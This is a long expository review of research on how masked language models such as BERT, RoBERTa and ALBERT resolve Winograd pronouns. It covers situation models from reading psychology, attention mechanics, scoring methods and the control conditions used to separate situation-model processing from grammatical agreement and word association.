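# Situation models and syntactic agreement in masked language models, and the control conditions that separate them

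## Two accounts of how a masked language model resolves a pronoun

Pronoun resolution is the task of working out which person or thing a pronoun such as "he" or "it" refers to. Readers do this mostly without noticing, and any program that translates a text or answers questions about it has to do the same. Grammar sometimes settles the referent, but often the reader has to know something about the world. Pronouns are therefore useful for studying how much of a described situation a language model represents when it processes a sentence.

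Much of the detailed work on this question uses masked language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict hidden words from the words on both sides. BERT, which Google researchers introduced in 2018, is the best known. RoBERTa and ALBERT are later variants. All three are small by present standards, but anyone can download them, and a researcher can read or overwrite any number inside them while they process a sentence.

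In the sentence "Paul tried to call George but he wasn't successful," "he" refers to Paul. If the last word is "available" instead, "he" refers to George. A Winograd pair is two sentences like these that differ in one word or phrase, where the difference changes what an ambiguous pronoun refers to. It is named after the computer scientist Terry Winograd, who used examples of this kind in 1972. Paul and George are the candidates, the two noun phrases the pronoun could refer to, and "successful" or "available" is the context word.

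Grammar doesn't resolve the pronoun in this pair, because "he wasn't" fits both men. The context word isn't enough by itself either, since if George had tried to call Paul, the unsuccessful one would be George. Yamakoshi, McClelland and colleagues (2023), in *Causal interventions expose implicit situation models for commonsense language understanding*, trace the answer to the phrase "tried to call". A person who tries something can succeed or fail, and a person who receives a call can be free or busy, so "successful" describes Paul and "available" describes George. To get the pair right, a reader has to combine the context word with the earlier phrase and know what calling someone involves.

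If "They" replaces Paul, the verb is enough to show who the blank refers to, and the sentence needs no further words. In "They tried to call George but ____ weren't", the plural verb goes with "They". In "They tried to call George but ____ wasn't", the singular verb goes with George. A reader can tell this without knowing anything about telephones, because it depends on agreement, the grammatical matching of words in number or gender, as in "he was" and "they were".

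A masked language model might resolve a pronoun by combining information from the whole sentence into a representation of the situation and using that to find the referent. Or it might match a grammatical cue, such as the number of the nearest verb, to a candidate referent.

### Situation models in the psychology of reading

Until the early 1980s, many cognitive psychologists thought of comprehension as building a mental record of the text itself. In 1983, Philip Johnson-Laird in one book and Teun van Dijk and Walter Kintsch in another argued that readers also build a representation of what the text describes. Johnson-Laird called it a mental model, and van Dijk and Kintsch called it a situation model. *Situation Models in Language Comprehension and Memory* (Zwaan and Radvansky, 1998) reviewed the next fifteen years of experiments and defined situation models as "integrated mental representations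 of a described state of affairs".

Johnson-Laird's example was a football game. A model of a game has to represent a sequence of events at various places, what caused what, and players who have intentions and are subject to both physics and the rules. Zwaan and Radvansky sort this material into five dimensions: time, space, causation, intention, and the people and objects involved. The text states some of it, and the reader infers the rest. Yamakoshi and colleagues emphasize the inferred part, the entities and relations that a text only implies.

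A situation model also differs from what psychologists call a schema, which is general knowledge about a type of situation, such as how restaurant visits usually go. A situation model represents one particular situation, such as a single lunch, and the schema supplies some of its parts. In the Paul and George sentence, the schema is the knowledge that calls sometimes go unanswered, and the situation model represents this call, with Paul at one end, George at the other, and the outcome still open.

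The classic experiment on situation models predates the term. In 1972 John Bransford, Richard Barclay and Jeffery Franks had people listen to sentences and later asked them which ones they had heard. People who had heard "Three turtles rested on a floating log, and a fish swam beneath them" often wrongly recognised a version that ended in "beneath it". People who had heard that the turtles rested *beside* the log rarely made the same mistake, even though the change in wording was identical. If the turtles are on the log, a fish beneath them is also beneath the log, so the two versions describe the same scene, whereas if the turtles are beside the log, the versions describe different scenes. People remembered the situation, since a record of the words alone can't explain why they confused the pronouns in one case and rarely did in the other.

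Readers don't build such a representation in every task, though. Zwaan and Radvansky cite a 1996 experiment by Murray Singer and Michael Halldorson, in which people read that Terry was unhappy with either his dental health or his dental bill, and then phoned the dentist. Ordinary readers were quicker to answer whether dentists require appointments after the "health" version, where that knowledge explains the phone call. Readers told to proofread showed no such difference. Masked language models are trained to fill in missing words, and it is not obvious in advance whether that task is more like reading or proofreading.

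A recent study further complicates the evidence from human readers. In *Representing object state change during sentence comprehension* (2026), Hambric, Sides and colleagues tried to replicate a Portuguese finding about dropped objects. Portuguese readers had been faster to confirm that a picture of a smashed tomato matched an object in the sentence when the sentence described a bowling ball, rather than a balloon, falling on the tomato. The text doesn't state the ball's weight, so the readers must have supplied it. The researchers found no such difference in speed among 93 English speakers. They found it in only one later experiment, with sentences such as "A tomato came in contact with a falling brick", and only when the tomato was the grammatical subject. It disappeared again when they returned to wording closer to the original, although the implied event did affect accuracy in both of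 these last experiments.

Hambric and colleagues conclude that readers do not automatically represent a change in an object's state, and that whether they do depends on the sentence's causal structure and syntax. One positive result on speed that disappeared when the wording changed is weak support for any particular explanation, but it is decent evidence against assuming that every human reader has a rich situation model ready after every sentence. Grammar also seems to affect what goes into the model.

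Yamakoshi and colleagues claim fairly little about neural networks. They say that a model behaves *as if* it has a situation model if its predictions flip sharply between the two sentences of a Winograd pair and the researcher has controlled for possible confounds. They distinguish this from the stronger claim that networks construct the same kind of situation models as people do in general.

### Masked prediction, layers and attention

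A masked language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) picked 15% of the tokens in each training sequence at random and trained the network to recover them. They replaced 80% of the picked tokens with a mask symbol. They swapped another 10% for random tokens and left the last 10% unchanged, because the mask symbol doesn't appear when people later adapt the model to other tasks.

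In a pronoun experiment, the researcher hides the pronoun. The model gives every entry in its vocabulary a probability of filling the hidden position, called the mask. The researcher then compares the probabilities of "Paul" and "George" and takes the more probable name as the model's preference.

The network uses words on both sides of the pronoun, which matters in the Paul and George pair because the context word comes after the pronoun. A decoder-only model, such as Llama or GPT, predicts each word from the words before it, so at the position of "he" it has no access to "successful". To include GPT-4 for comparison, Yamakoshi and colleagues had to show it the complete sentence and then ask a question about it.

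BERT and its relatives are transformers, the design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced. At each token position the network keeps a vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers. At the start this vector encodes little more than which token is there and where it stands in the sequence. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer does two things: an attention step, which brings in information from other positions, and a feed-forward step, which processes each position separately. The network adds the result of each step to the vector already there and rescales the sum. The vector at a position is therefore a running total of everything the layers so far have contributed, and "running vector" is a fair name for it. (Interpretability researchers usually say "residual stream".)

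Since the feed-forward step never looks beyond its own position, attention is the only way for information about "successful" to get from the end of the sentence to the position of "Paul". Each attention step consists of several attention heads working side by side. A head computes three shorter vectors from the running vector at every position: a query, a key and a value. For position $i$, it compares the query $q_i$ with the key $k_j$ of every position $j$, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted sum of the values:

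$$a_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right), \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, v_j$$

Here $d_k$ is the length of the query and key vectors, which is 64 in both the BERT and ALBERT models. If a head's query at the mask matches the key at "George" much better than the key at "Paul", most of what the head brings to the mask is the value from "George". Queries and keys together determine where a position gets its information, and values are the information it gets. This distinction will be useful later because an experimenter can change any one of the three without changing the others.

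Within a single attention layer, any position can draw on any other, however far apart they are. The architecture therefore allows "successful" to influence the mask directly in the first layer. If its influence takes a longer route, training produced that route.

### How BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT differ

The three families share this machinery but differ in their training and in how many separate weights (the numbers that training adjusts) they store.

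| | BERT-large | RoBERTa-large | ALBERT-xxlarge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 24 | 24 | 12 |
| Numbers in each running vector | 1,024 | 1,024 | 4,096 |
| Attention heads per layer | 16 | 16 | 64 |
| Weights | separate for each layer | separate for each layer | one set for all layers |
| Training task besides masked prediction | does the second passage follow the first? | none | are the two passages in the right order? |

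RoBERTa is BERT with a better training recipe. Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) concluded in *RoBERTa* that BERT had been trained far too little. They kept the architecture but trained for longer, on over 160 gigabytes of text compared with BERT's 16, and chose new positions to mask each time a passage was repeated. They also dropped BERT's second training task. About 31 gigabytes of the new text came from a collection that its makers had filtered to match the story-like style of Winograd sentences, so RoBERTa's scores on Winograd pairs come from a model trained on more text of this kind than it would have seen by chance.

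*ALBERT* (Lan, Chen and colleagues, 2019) changes the architecture, mainly by using the same weights in every layer so that larger models fit in memory. The largest version, ALBERT-xxlarge, has about 235 million parameters to BERT-large's 334 million, though its running vectors are four times as long and it processes training data about three times more slowly. ALBERT also hides runs of up to three words at a time, and its second training task is harder than BERT's. BERT judges whether two passages belong together, which a model can often do from their topics alone. ALBERT judges whether two consecutive passages have been swapped, which requires some grasp of how one leads to the other. This might conceivably help with described situations, but Lan and colleagues changed several things at once, so a gap between ALBERT and BERT on pronouns can't be attributed to any one of them.

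ALBERT's shared weights make it easier to trace information through the model. Head 8 of layer 3 and head 8 of layer 9 use the same weights to compute queries, keys and values, applied to running vectors that have changed in the meantime, whereas in BERT the two heads share only a number. Yamakoshi and colleagues did their detailed analysis on ALBERT-xxlarge partly for this reason and partly because it resolved more of their Winograd pairs than any other open model they tried.

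Sharing weights does not make the layers redundant. Lan and colleagues measured how much each layer changes its input in ALBERT-large, a smaller version with 24 layers. The changes were smoother than in BERT-large but did not fall to zero, even in the last layers, so it still makes sense to ask what happens at layer 4 and at layer 10.

### Where each account expects the information to go

Layers give a kind of clock, and token positions give a map. Each account then implies a route and a timetable.

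Suppose the language model uses something like a situation model. The two sentences of a pair initially differ only at the context word. "Successful" can't resolve the pronoun until it is combined with "tried to call", so the difference should next appear at other words in the sentence, where that combination happens. It should then spread to the candidates, so that the running vector at "Paul" reflects that Paul is the one whose success is in question. The answer should reach the mask position late. Classical theories of comprehension give reason to expect such a delay, since a reader can't know in advance which aspects of a situation will matter and has to work them out along the way.

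If the model relies on agreement, it can resolve the pronoun in few steps. The sentences differ at the verb, "wasn't" or "weren't", which is right next to the mask. One attention step can carry the verb's number to the mask position, where the model then only has to select the candidate with the matching number. The difference between the sentences should therefore show up at the mask in earlier layers and hardly anywhere else.

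An experimenter can check this by replacing the running vector at one position and layer with the vector from the partner sentence and measuring how far the model's preference moves. If it moves a lot, that position carried the relevant difference at that layer.

If the context word influenced the mask directly and nothing else in the sentence mattered, that would be strong evidence against the situation-model account. The account predicts a long route through other words, but finding one wouldn't be enough to confirm it, because information might collect at a word in the middle of the sentence for reasons unrelated to representing a phone call. Yamakoshi and colleagues also raise the possibility of a lexical shortcut. Told that something "was tasty", anyone would choose a pie over a boat without reading the rest of the sentence. A model that works this way could ignore "tried to call" and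 use only the context word and the candidates, which would involve neither a situation model nor agreement.

An extremely minimal situation model may be enough to resolve a pronoun. The full situation behind a phone call includes the device, the ringing and many other things that have no bearing on the pronoun, and Yamakoshi and colleagues observe that any workable interpreter has to bring in only the relations the task requires. Requiring so little is reasonable, but it makes the account harder to refute, because the less a situation model has to contain, the more it looks like a well-chosen association between a few words.

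### Why correct answers can't decide

Counting correct answers is simpler, and is enough for some purposes. A model that always favours the first name gets one sentence of each Winograd pair right and the other wrong, so a model that gets both right must be sensitive to the context word. But the result doesn't show how the model uses that word. Combining "successful" with "tried to call" produces the right answer, but in pairs that mention a pie and a boat, so does simple word association.

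Sentences with a grammatical cue are worse for telling the two accounts apart. In "They tried to call George but ____ weren't successful", the plural verb and a context word both point to "They", so a correct answer fits either account. Wrong answers are ambiguous too, because a model might carry the relevant information through several layers and still rank the other name higher. Yamakoshi and colleagues therefore wrote versions of their sentences that separate the two cues, and then also looked inside the network.

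The two accounts are compatible, and people use both agreement and situation models to resolve pronouns. In Zwaan and Radvansky's description, a reader who meets "he" after a sentence about Peter looks for someone male already in the situation model, and so checks agreement against that model. World knowledge also helps where grammar can't. Zwaan and Radvansky cite a study in which pilots resolved pronouns in stories about aviation more accurately than non-pilots did, while the two groups did equally well on general stories.

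The two accounts are even less exclusive in a transformer. ALBERT-xxlarge has 64 attention heads in each layer, which work in parallel and add to the same running vectors. One head can bring the verb's number to the mask while another moves information from the context word to the candidates, and the final preference reflects the sum. When the verb alone determines the answer, the model may still process the context word as it otherwise would, but its output alone doesn't show whether it does.

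## How well masked language models resolve Winograd pronouns

BERT and related models give surprisingly few correct answers on Winograd pairs, and the number depends on the scoring rule. Correct answers don't show how a model reached them, but there is little to explain unless a model gives a fair number of them.

### Strict and weak scores

Take a Winograd pair with sentences $s_A$ and $s_B$, and let $N_A$ and $N_B$ be the candidates that are correct in each. A model's preference in a sentence is the ratio of the probabilities it gives the two candidates at the mask:

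$$r_A = \frac{P(N_A \mid s_A)}{P(N_B \mid s_A)}, \qquad r_B = \frac{P(N_A \mid s_B)}{P(N_B \mid s_B)}$$

Both ratios have $N_A$ on top, so a model that resolves the pair has $r_A$ above 1 and $r_B$ below 1. Yamakoshi and colleagues apply two tests to each pair:

$$\text{strict: } r_A > 1 \text{ and } r_B < 1 \qquad\qquad \text{weak: } r_A > r_B$$

The strict score is the share of pairs that pass the strict test, and the weak score is the share that pass the weak test. Suppose a model gives Paul a probability of 6% and George 3% in the sentence that ends in "successful", and Paul 5% and George 4% in the one that ends in "available". The ratio of Paul's probability to George's falls from 2 to 1.25, which is a shift in the right direction, so the pair passes the weak test. But Paul is more probable in both sentences, so the pair fails the strict test. It would pass both tests if the model gave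 Paul 3% and George 6% in the second sentence.

A model that ignores the context word has the same ratio in both sentences. That ratio can't be both above and below 1, so the model's strict score is 0%. A model that picks a candidate at random for each sentence gets both right a quarter of the time, so it scores 25%. More generally, a model that matches candidates to sentences at random will be right in half of the pairs where its answer changes. If its answer always changed, it would score 50% by chance.

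A strict score of 15% or 30% is therefore hard to read without knowing how often the model gets both sentences wrong. Ordinary single-sentence accuracy supplies that. If $b$ is the share of pairs with both sentences right and $w$ the share with both wrong, every other pair contributes one right answer, and the accuracy $a$ is

$$a = b + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - b - w), \quad\text{so}\quad b - w = 2a - 1$$

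At chance, $b$ and $w$ are equal. Chance on the weak score is 50%, because changing a word always shifts the probabilities a little, and for a model that cannot resolve the pronoun, the shift is in the right direction about half the time.

### Scores on 200 pairs

Yamakoshi and colleagues tested eight masked language models on 200 pairs without extra training. In the context-only condition, only the context word shows which candidate the pronoun refers to. In the syntax-only condition, only the verb's number shows this, and in the combined condition both cues point to the same candidate. All scores are percentages.

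| Model | Strict, context-only | Strict, syntax-only | Strict, combined | Weak, context-only | Weak, syntax-only | Weak, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 11.0 | 81.5 | 83.5 | 59.5 | 99.5 | 100 |
| BERT-large | 15.5 | 81.5 | 80.5 | 65.0 | 100 | 99.5 |
| RoBERTa-base | 8.5 | 69.5 | 72.5 | 59.0 | 100 | 100 |
| RoBERTa-large | 12.5 | 64.0 | 66.0 | 70.0 | 99.0 | 99.5 |
| ALBERT-base | 12.5 | 60.0 | 84.5 | 56.0 | 95.5 | 99.0 |
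| ALBERT-large | 14.5 | 78.0 | 89.0 | 57.0 | 98.0 | 99.5 |
| ALBERT-xlarge | 18.5 | 90.0 | 91.0 | 59.5 | 100 | 99.5 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 31.5 | 88.5 | 88.5 | 81.5 | 100 | 100 |

When the context word is the only cue, BERT-base resolves 22 of 200 pairs, RoBERTa-large 25 and ALBERT-xxlarge 63. When the only cue is the verb's agreement in number, every model resolves between 60% and 90% of pairs. Adding the context word to the agreement cue helps ALBERT-base and ALBERT-large considerably but barely helps the other six models.

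BERT-base's weak score of 59.5% corresponds to 119 of 200 pairs. A model that shifted at random would average 100, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{200 \times 0.5 \times 0.5} \approx 7.1$, so 119 is 2.7 standard deviations above chance. Chance alone would produce a result at least that far from 100, in either direction, a little under 1% of the time. BERT-base therefore does respond to the context word, but the evidence isn't overwhelming, because the result would narrowly miss the 0.6% threshold that a Bonferroni correction sets for testing eight models. ALBERT-base, with 112 pairs, and ALBERT-large, with 114, don't reach even the usual 5% threshold. The scores of RoBERTa-large, with 140, and ALBERT-xxlarge, with 163, are far too high to attribute to chance.

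A model can also lose points on the strict score because it prefers one candidate regardless of context. In the syntax-only condition, RoBERTa-large shifts in the right direction in 198 of 200 pairs but resolves only 128. It clearly picks up the verb's number, but in 70 of those pairs its preference for one candidate outweighs the verb's effect. Frequent names and nouns are more likely predictions whatever the sentence is about. Some of the failures in the context-only condition must have the same cause, so it is worth reporting both scores.

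People scored 94.1% strict in the context-only condition, but pooling seems to have raised that figure considerably. Yamakoshi and colleagues collected about 20 judgments per sentence from 199 people and made sure that nobody saw both sentences of a pair, so the strict score must come from pooled answers. On single sentences, people were right 87% of the time. At that rate, someone whose answers were independent would get both sentences of a pair right only 76% of the time.

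The same caution applies to the comparison with GPT-4. The March 2023 version had a strict score of 51.0%, or 67.3% when prompted to reason before answering. On single sentences, the reasoning version scored 82%, five points below people. The 27-point gap on the strict score makes the difference look much bigger.

### What a model gets right from part of a sentence

Two years earlier, Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Back to Square One*, had argued that most of the apparent progress on Winograd sentences came from training models on large sets of solved examples, and that lax scoring and flawed test sentences inflated the results further. Their remedy for the scoring is the group score, which gives a set of closely related inputs the score of its worst member:

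$$\text{groupScore}(x_i) = \min_j f(x_{ij})$$

Here $f$ is any measure of success on a single input $x_{ij}$ in group $x_i$. When the group is a Winograd pair and $f$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average group score is the strict score. The general form also covers larger groups, such as a sentence with all its paraphrases, and tasks like translation, where answer quality is a matter of degree.

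To look for flaws in the sentences, Elazar and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large (trained it further) on labelled examples from WinoGrande, a set of some 44,000 Winograd-style sentences written by crowd workers. They then tested the model on other WinoGrande sentences and on the Winograd Schema Challenge, 273 sentences that experts wrote to test common sense. They also tested it on a version of the Challenge that leaves out 37 sentences earlier researchers had found solvable by simple association.

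Two controls remove the information needed to resolve the pronoun. The first deletes both candidates from the text, leaving something like "doesn't fit into because it is too large". The second keeps only the part with the pronoun, "because it is too large". The model still has to choose between the trophy and the suitcase, because the input lists each separately as a possible answer. The table gives single-sentence accuracy and then the group score, in percent.

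| Test sentences | Whole sentence | Candidates removed | Pronoun's part only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winograd Schema Challenge | 89.71 / 79.41 | 60.72 / 40.35 | 64.88 / 33.88 |
| Challenge, filtered | 89.45 / 79.09 | 58.06 / 34.41 | 59.90 / 25.00 |
| WinoGrande | 71.49 / 58.45 | 53.07 / 31.05 | 53.11 / 22.34 |

If a model scores above chance on a fragment, it has a source of answers other than the described situation. In one Challenge sentence, someone with two broken ankles walks with crutches, and "they" should be unnecessary in a month. People call crutches unnecessary but not ankles, so the word "unnecessary" is enough to identify the answer. The model may also have memorized answers. The fine-tuned model solved both fragments of the trophy sentence, which has no such clue, but the sentence is famous. Elazar and colleagues found it on several websites, two of which were in the web crawl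 that supplied part of RoBERTa's training text.

Filtering left quite a lot of association in the Challenge. When the model sees only the part of the sentence containing the pronoun, its group score is 25.00%, which matches the 25% baseline that Elazar and colleagues use, but its accuracy is 59.90%. Together, these figures mean that the model gets both sentences right in 25% of pairs and both wrong in only about 5%, whereas guessing would make those shares equal. WinoGrande shows less association, with accuracies of 53% on both fragments.

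An appendix repeats the experiment with a training method that keeps RoBERTa's original word-prediction output instead of adding a new one. Scores on whole sentences barely change, and group scores on fragments mostly fall below 25%. Elazar and colleagues take the low fragment scores to mean that this model relies less on such shortcuts. The same arithmetic makes that interpretation doubtful for the part of the Challenge sentences containing the pronoun, where the model got both right in 22% of pairs and both wrong in 4%.

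A model may not use a shortcut on the whole sentence just because it works on a fragment, and such shortcuts can't explain all of the fine-tuned model's performance. Its group score on the Challenge is 79% with the whole sentence and 34% with only the part containing the pronoun, so for many pairs it needs the rest of the sentence.

Yamakoshi and colleagues ran a cruder check of this kind on their own 200 pairs. They compared the context word's vector at the input to the first layer, before the rest of the sentence has affected it, with the two candidates' vectors, and picked the more similar candidate. This resolved 15.5% or 16.5% of pairs, depending on the similarity measure. It resolved 9 or 10 of the 63 pairs that ALBERT-xxlarge resolves, and the expected overlap would be about 10 if the two methods' successes were independent. So this similarity doesn't account for ALBERT-xxlarge's successes,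 although subtler associations might.

### Hiding the context word instead of the pronoun

Fine-tuning on thousands of Winograd sentences may itself teach a model facts about the world, for instance that steel is hard. Elazar and colleagues therefore also tested BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT without it. They didn't hide the pronoun, because candidates often consist of several tokens. If the tokenizer splits "suitcase" into "suit" and "case", the model needs two masks for it and one for "trophy", and the number of masks gives away which answer is on offer. (The 200 pairs of Yamakoshi and colleagues include 28 with this problem. They used several masks and averaged the log probabilities. Any resulting bias towards one candidate should be much the same in both sentences, so it will distort the strict score more than the weak one.)

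One test of Winograd pronoun resolution replaces the pronoun with the correct candidate and hides the context word, as in "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because the trophy is too ____". The model has to prefer "large" to "small" here, and "small" to "large" when "the suitcase" replaces the pronoun.

| Model | Challenge, accuracy | Challenge, group | WinoGrande, accuracy | WinoGrande, group | WinoGrande, both wrong |
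|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 56.52 | 15.22 | 53.12 | 11.11 | 4.9 |
| BERT-large | 61.41 | 23.91 | 55.56 | 12.50 | 1.4 |
| RoBERTa-base | 63.04 | 27.17 | 56.25 | 14.58 | 2.1 |
| RoBERTa-large | 73.91 | 47.83 | 54.86 | 12.50 | 2.8 |
| ALBERT-base | 55.43 | 13.04 | 52.78 | 7.64 | 2.1 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 78.80 | 57.61 | 58.68 | 20.83 | 3.5 |

RoBERTa-large and ALBERT-xxlarge do well on the Winograd Schema Challenge and still score 42% and 55% on its filtered version. On WinoGrande, every group score is below 25%. Elazar and colleagues trust WinoGrande more because the Challenge contains so many clues that give away the answer, and they conclude that all the models perform at chance.

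That conclusion is too strong. A model guessing at random would get both sentences right as often as both wrong, but ALBERT-xxlarge gets both right six times as often as both wrong. These models mostly give the same answer to both sentences, which keeps the group score low, but when their answer changes, it usually changes correctly. BERT-base is the only model for which the difference is small enough that chance could plausibly explain it. These results don't show that the models have common sense, because an association between the candidate and the context word would produce the same pattern.

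Elazar and colleagues also acknowledge that hiding the context word may test a different mechanism. When they fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on both versions of the same sentences, its group score was 55.93% on the original version and 64.97% on the new one, so they treat the new version as easier and its scores as an upper bound. This accounts for the difference in difficulty but not for a possible difference in mechanism. Once "the trophy" replaces "it", there is no pronoun left to resolve, and the model only has to pick a fitting adjective for an object the sentence names. A model could be good at picking adjectives and bad at resolving pronouns, or the reverse.

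Hiding the context word and hiding the pronoun give similar scores. RoBERTa-large gets 12.5% both on WinoGrande with the context word hidden and on Yamakoshi and colleagues' 200 pairs, most of which come from WinoGrande, with the pronoun hidden. ALBERT-xxlarge gets 20.8% and 31.5%, respectively. The comparison is loose because the pairs differ, but the low scores evidently aren't specific to one method.

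Elazar and colleagues then fine-tuned on growing amounts of WinoGrande. ALBERT-xxlarge's group score rose from 17% with no examples to 53% with 2,000, and then only to 64% with 16,000. They take the slow rise as a sign that the models learned their common sense from the examples and had almost none before. But they also mention that ALBERT may already have had some of the knowledge and learned from the examples how to apply it, and the fast initial rise fits that explanation.

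### Newer models

All these scores belong to models from 2018 and 2019. *BERTs are Generative In-Context Learners* (Samuel, 2024) tested a masked language model from 2020, DeBERTa with 1.5 billion parameters, without fine-tuning. The model got 74.0% of single sentences right on the Winograd Schema Challenge and 61.0% on WinoGrande. With solved examples in the prompt, it reached 85.6% and 68.8%, well ahead of a GPT-3 model of similar size.

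Masked prediction has since returned at a larger scale in diffusion language models, such as the 8-billion-parameter LLaDA, which generate text by filling in masks over several rounds. The survey *Discrete Diffusion in Large Language and Multimodal Models* (2025) explains that LLaDA's network, like BERT, sees the entire sequence while it predicts the hidden tokens. In *Large Language Diffusion Models* (2025), LLaDA scores 74.8% on WinoGrande when given five solved examples, close to the 77.3% of Llama 3 8B, a decoder-only model of the same size. In an October 2026 comparison in *Think Twice* (2026), the technical report for the Metis-1.6 models, a range of small open models still scored between 61% and 71% on WinoGrande.

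By early 2025, the leading models could answer nearly all of the original Challenge correctly. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) removed badly written questions from a sample and kept 195. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 3 wrong, OpenAI's o1 got 5 and DeepSeek-R1 got 7, while the much smaller Mistral Small got 39. With as few as three errors, it hardly matters whether scoring is by question or by pair, since three wrong answers can affect at most three pairs. Most of the models failed on a sentence about someone who stirs coffee with a pen and finds that "it got full of ink". They took "it" to mean the pen rather than the coffee, perhaps because pens and ink so often go together.

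High scores on the Challenge may partly reflect memorisation, as one widely used training corpus contains 58% of the Challenge's sentences. In *WinoWhat*, Gevers, De Marez and colleagues (2025) rewrote Winograd sentences so that the blank comes last and tested several families of decoder-only models. Llama 2 70B fell from 88% to 66% on 100 Challenge sentences and from 78% to 70% on WinoGrande, where Gevers and colleagues found little sign that memorisation caused the drop. Some of the decline on both sets may come from a change in scoring, because they measured the probability of the words after the blank in the original sentences but the probability of the candidate itself in the rewritten ones.

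Researchers now tend to assume that models perform well on Winograd sentences and ask how far that performance carries over. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) compares prompted models that do well on Winograd sentences with specialised pronoun-resolution systems, using sentences from real texts.

### How much there is to explain in BERT and RoBERTa

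If we assume that a model responds properly to the context word in some pairs and shifts at random in the rest, we can roughly estimate the number of proper responses from its weak score. BERT-base's score of 119 out of 200 corresponds to proper responses in 38 pairs, RoBERTa-large's score of 140 to 80 pairs, and ALBERT-xxlarge's score to 126 pairs.

Most of these are small shifts that leave the model's answer unchanged. BERT-base resolves only 22 pairs and RoBERTa-large 25, and some of these successes may be luck, because the strict score alone doesn't show how many pairs the model got backwards. Averages over so few sentences are noisy, which is partly why Yamakoshi and colleagues concentrate on ALBERT-xxlarge. From the verb's number alone, by contrast, BERT-base resolves 163 pairs and RoBERTa-large 128, which is plenty to study. For the context word, an account of BERT-base would mostly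 have to explain why one candidate becomes slightly more likely, and only occasionally why the model picks the right one.

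## The context-only, syntax-only, combined and synonym conditions

Besides the context-only, syntax-only and combined conditions, Yamakoshi and colleagues wrote a synonym condition, in which a word of similar meaning replaces the context word. The table shows the pair about Paul and George in all four conditions. Its last three columns show whether a model that relied on only one kind of information should change its preferred candidate between the two sentences.

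| Condition | Sentence pair | Informative cue | Agreement only | Situation model only | Word association only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context-only | Paul tried to call George but ____ wasn't *successful* / *available* | context word | no | yes | yes |
| Syntax-only | They tried to call George but ____ *weren't* / *wasn't* ____ | verb's number | yes | no | no |
| Combined | They tried to call George but ____ *weren't successful* / *wasn't available* | both | yes | yes | yes |
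| Synonym | Paul tried to call George but ____ wasn't *accessible* / *available* | context word, with the same answer twice | no | no | no |

Agreement and a situation model give opposite predictions in the context-only and syntax-only conditions. A situation model and word association give the same prediction in every row, so the four conditions can't separate those two. (Nobody associates "successful" with Paul rather than George, but many other pairs have candidates like "bottle" and "cup".)

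In the context-only condition, the verb is the same in both sentences, so agreement can't explain a change in the model's preference.

The syntax-only condition is mainly useful as a comparison, to show whether information inside the network takes a long route through the sentence whenever ALBERT resolves a pronoun or only when the cue is the context word.

A second gap near the end makes the sentence odd, though, which could itself affect how the network processes it. The combined condition fills that gap. If the network still processes the verb's number by the same route, the missing context word didn't produce that route.

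Changing any word in a sentence changes its vectors, so the synonym condition tests whether swapping vectors between sentences disturbs the prediction even when the meaning stays the same. "Accessible" and "available" both describe George, so swapping vectors between those two sentences should not change the prediction, and in ALBERT-xxlarge it had no significant effect. Each original pair gives two synonym pairs, one for each context word. In a pair about pouring water from a bottle into a cup, "empty" is paired with "emptied" and "full" with "filled".

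### Building the 200 pairs

Yamakoshi and colleagues started with 70 sentences from the Winograd Schema Challenge and 9,248 from the filtered training set of WinoGrande, but later excluded most of them.

| Step | Pairs left |
|---|---|
| Keep sentences whose partner is also in the set | 1,361 |
| Drop pairs in which a program couldn't locate the context word or the candidates | 1,140 |
| Keep pairs with a suitable verb and word order | 205 (38 Challenge, 167 WinoGrande) |
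| Drop pairs in which a candidate can't change number | 200 (38 Challenge, 162 WinoGrande) |

The starting figure for the Challenge can't be quite right, because the 38 remaining pairs contain 76 sentences. Yamakoshi and colleagues probably meant 70 pairs.

The verb requirement removed the most pairs. The verb after the pronoun had to be a form of "be" or "have", or in the present tense, because most English past-tense verbs are the same in the singular and the plural ("he failed", "they failed"). The two candidates also had to come before the mask, and the verb and context word after it. Together these requirements excluded 82% of the remaining pairs.

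The researchers then changed the number of one candidate by hand. "Cup" became "cups" and "detective" became "detectives". In a sentence about a pilot called Andrea, "Susan" became "her parents", because a name has no ordinary plural. They gave up on five pairs, including one in which James can count all the numbers on his fingers because they are "few" in one sentence and "many" in the other. Both words need a plural, so neither candidate can become singular.

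Finally, they adjusted some context words so that both sentences of a pair had the same number of tokens, because an interchange intervention, which swaps vectors between partner sentences, only works if the positions line up. This step removed no pairs. The final set had 200 pairs for each of the context-only, syntax-only and combined conditions, and 400 synonym pairs. The sentences and the code that cleaned them are public in taka-yamakoshi's repository *situation-models*, so anyone can add conditions.

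Changing the candidates can itself change a model's answer. *The Sensitivity of Language Models and Humans to Winograd Schema Perturbations* (Abdou, Ravishankar and colleagues, 2020) changed the number of both candidates in 253 Challenge sentences, so that "Sid" became "Sid and Johnny" and "Mark" became "Mark and Andrew", without changing the right answer. BERT-large gave the same answer as before in 69% of cases, RoBERTa-large in 77% and people in 95%. Replacing the candidates with synonyms or other names had a similar effect. The context-only sentences have different candidates from the other versions, so some of the difference in a model's behaviour may come from the candidates rather than the cue.

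### What WinoGrande's filter removed

Most of the 200 pairs come from *WinoGrande* (2019). Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues collected 77,000 sentences for it from crowd workers and kept the 68% that passed a check by three other workers. At least two of the three had to choose the right answer, and the answer couldn't be clear from the words around the pronoun alone.

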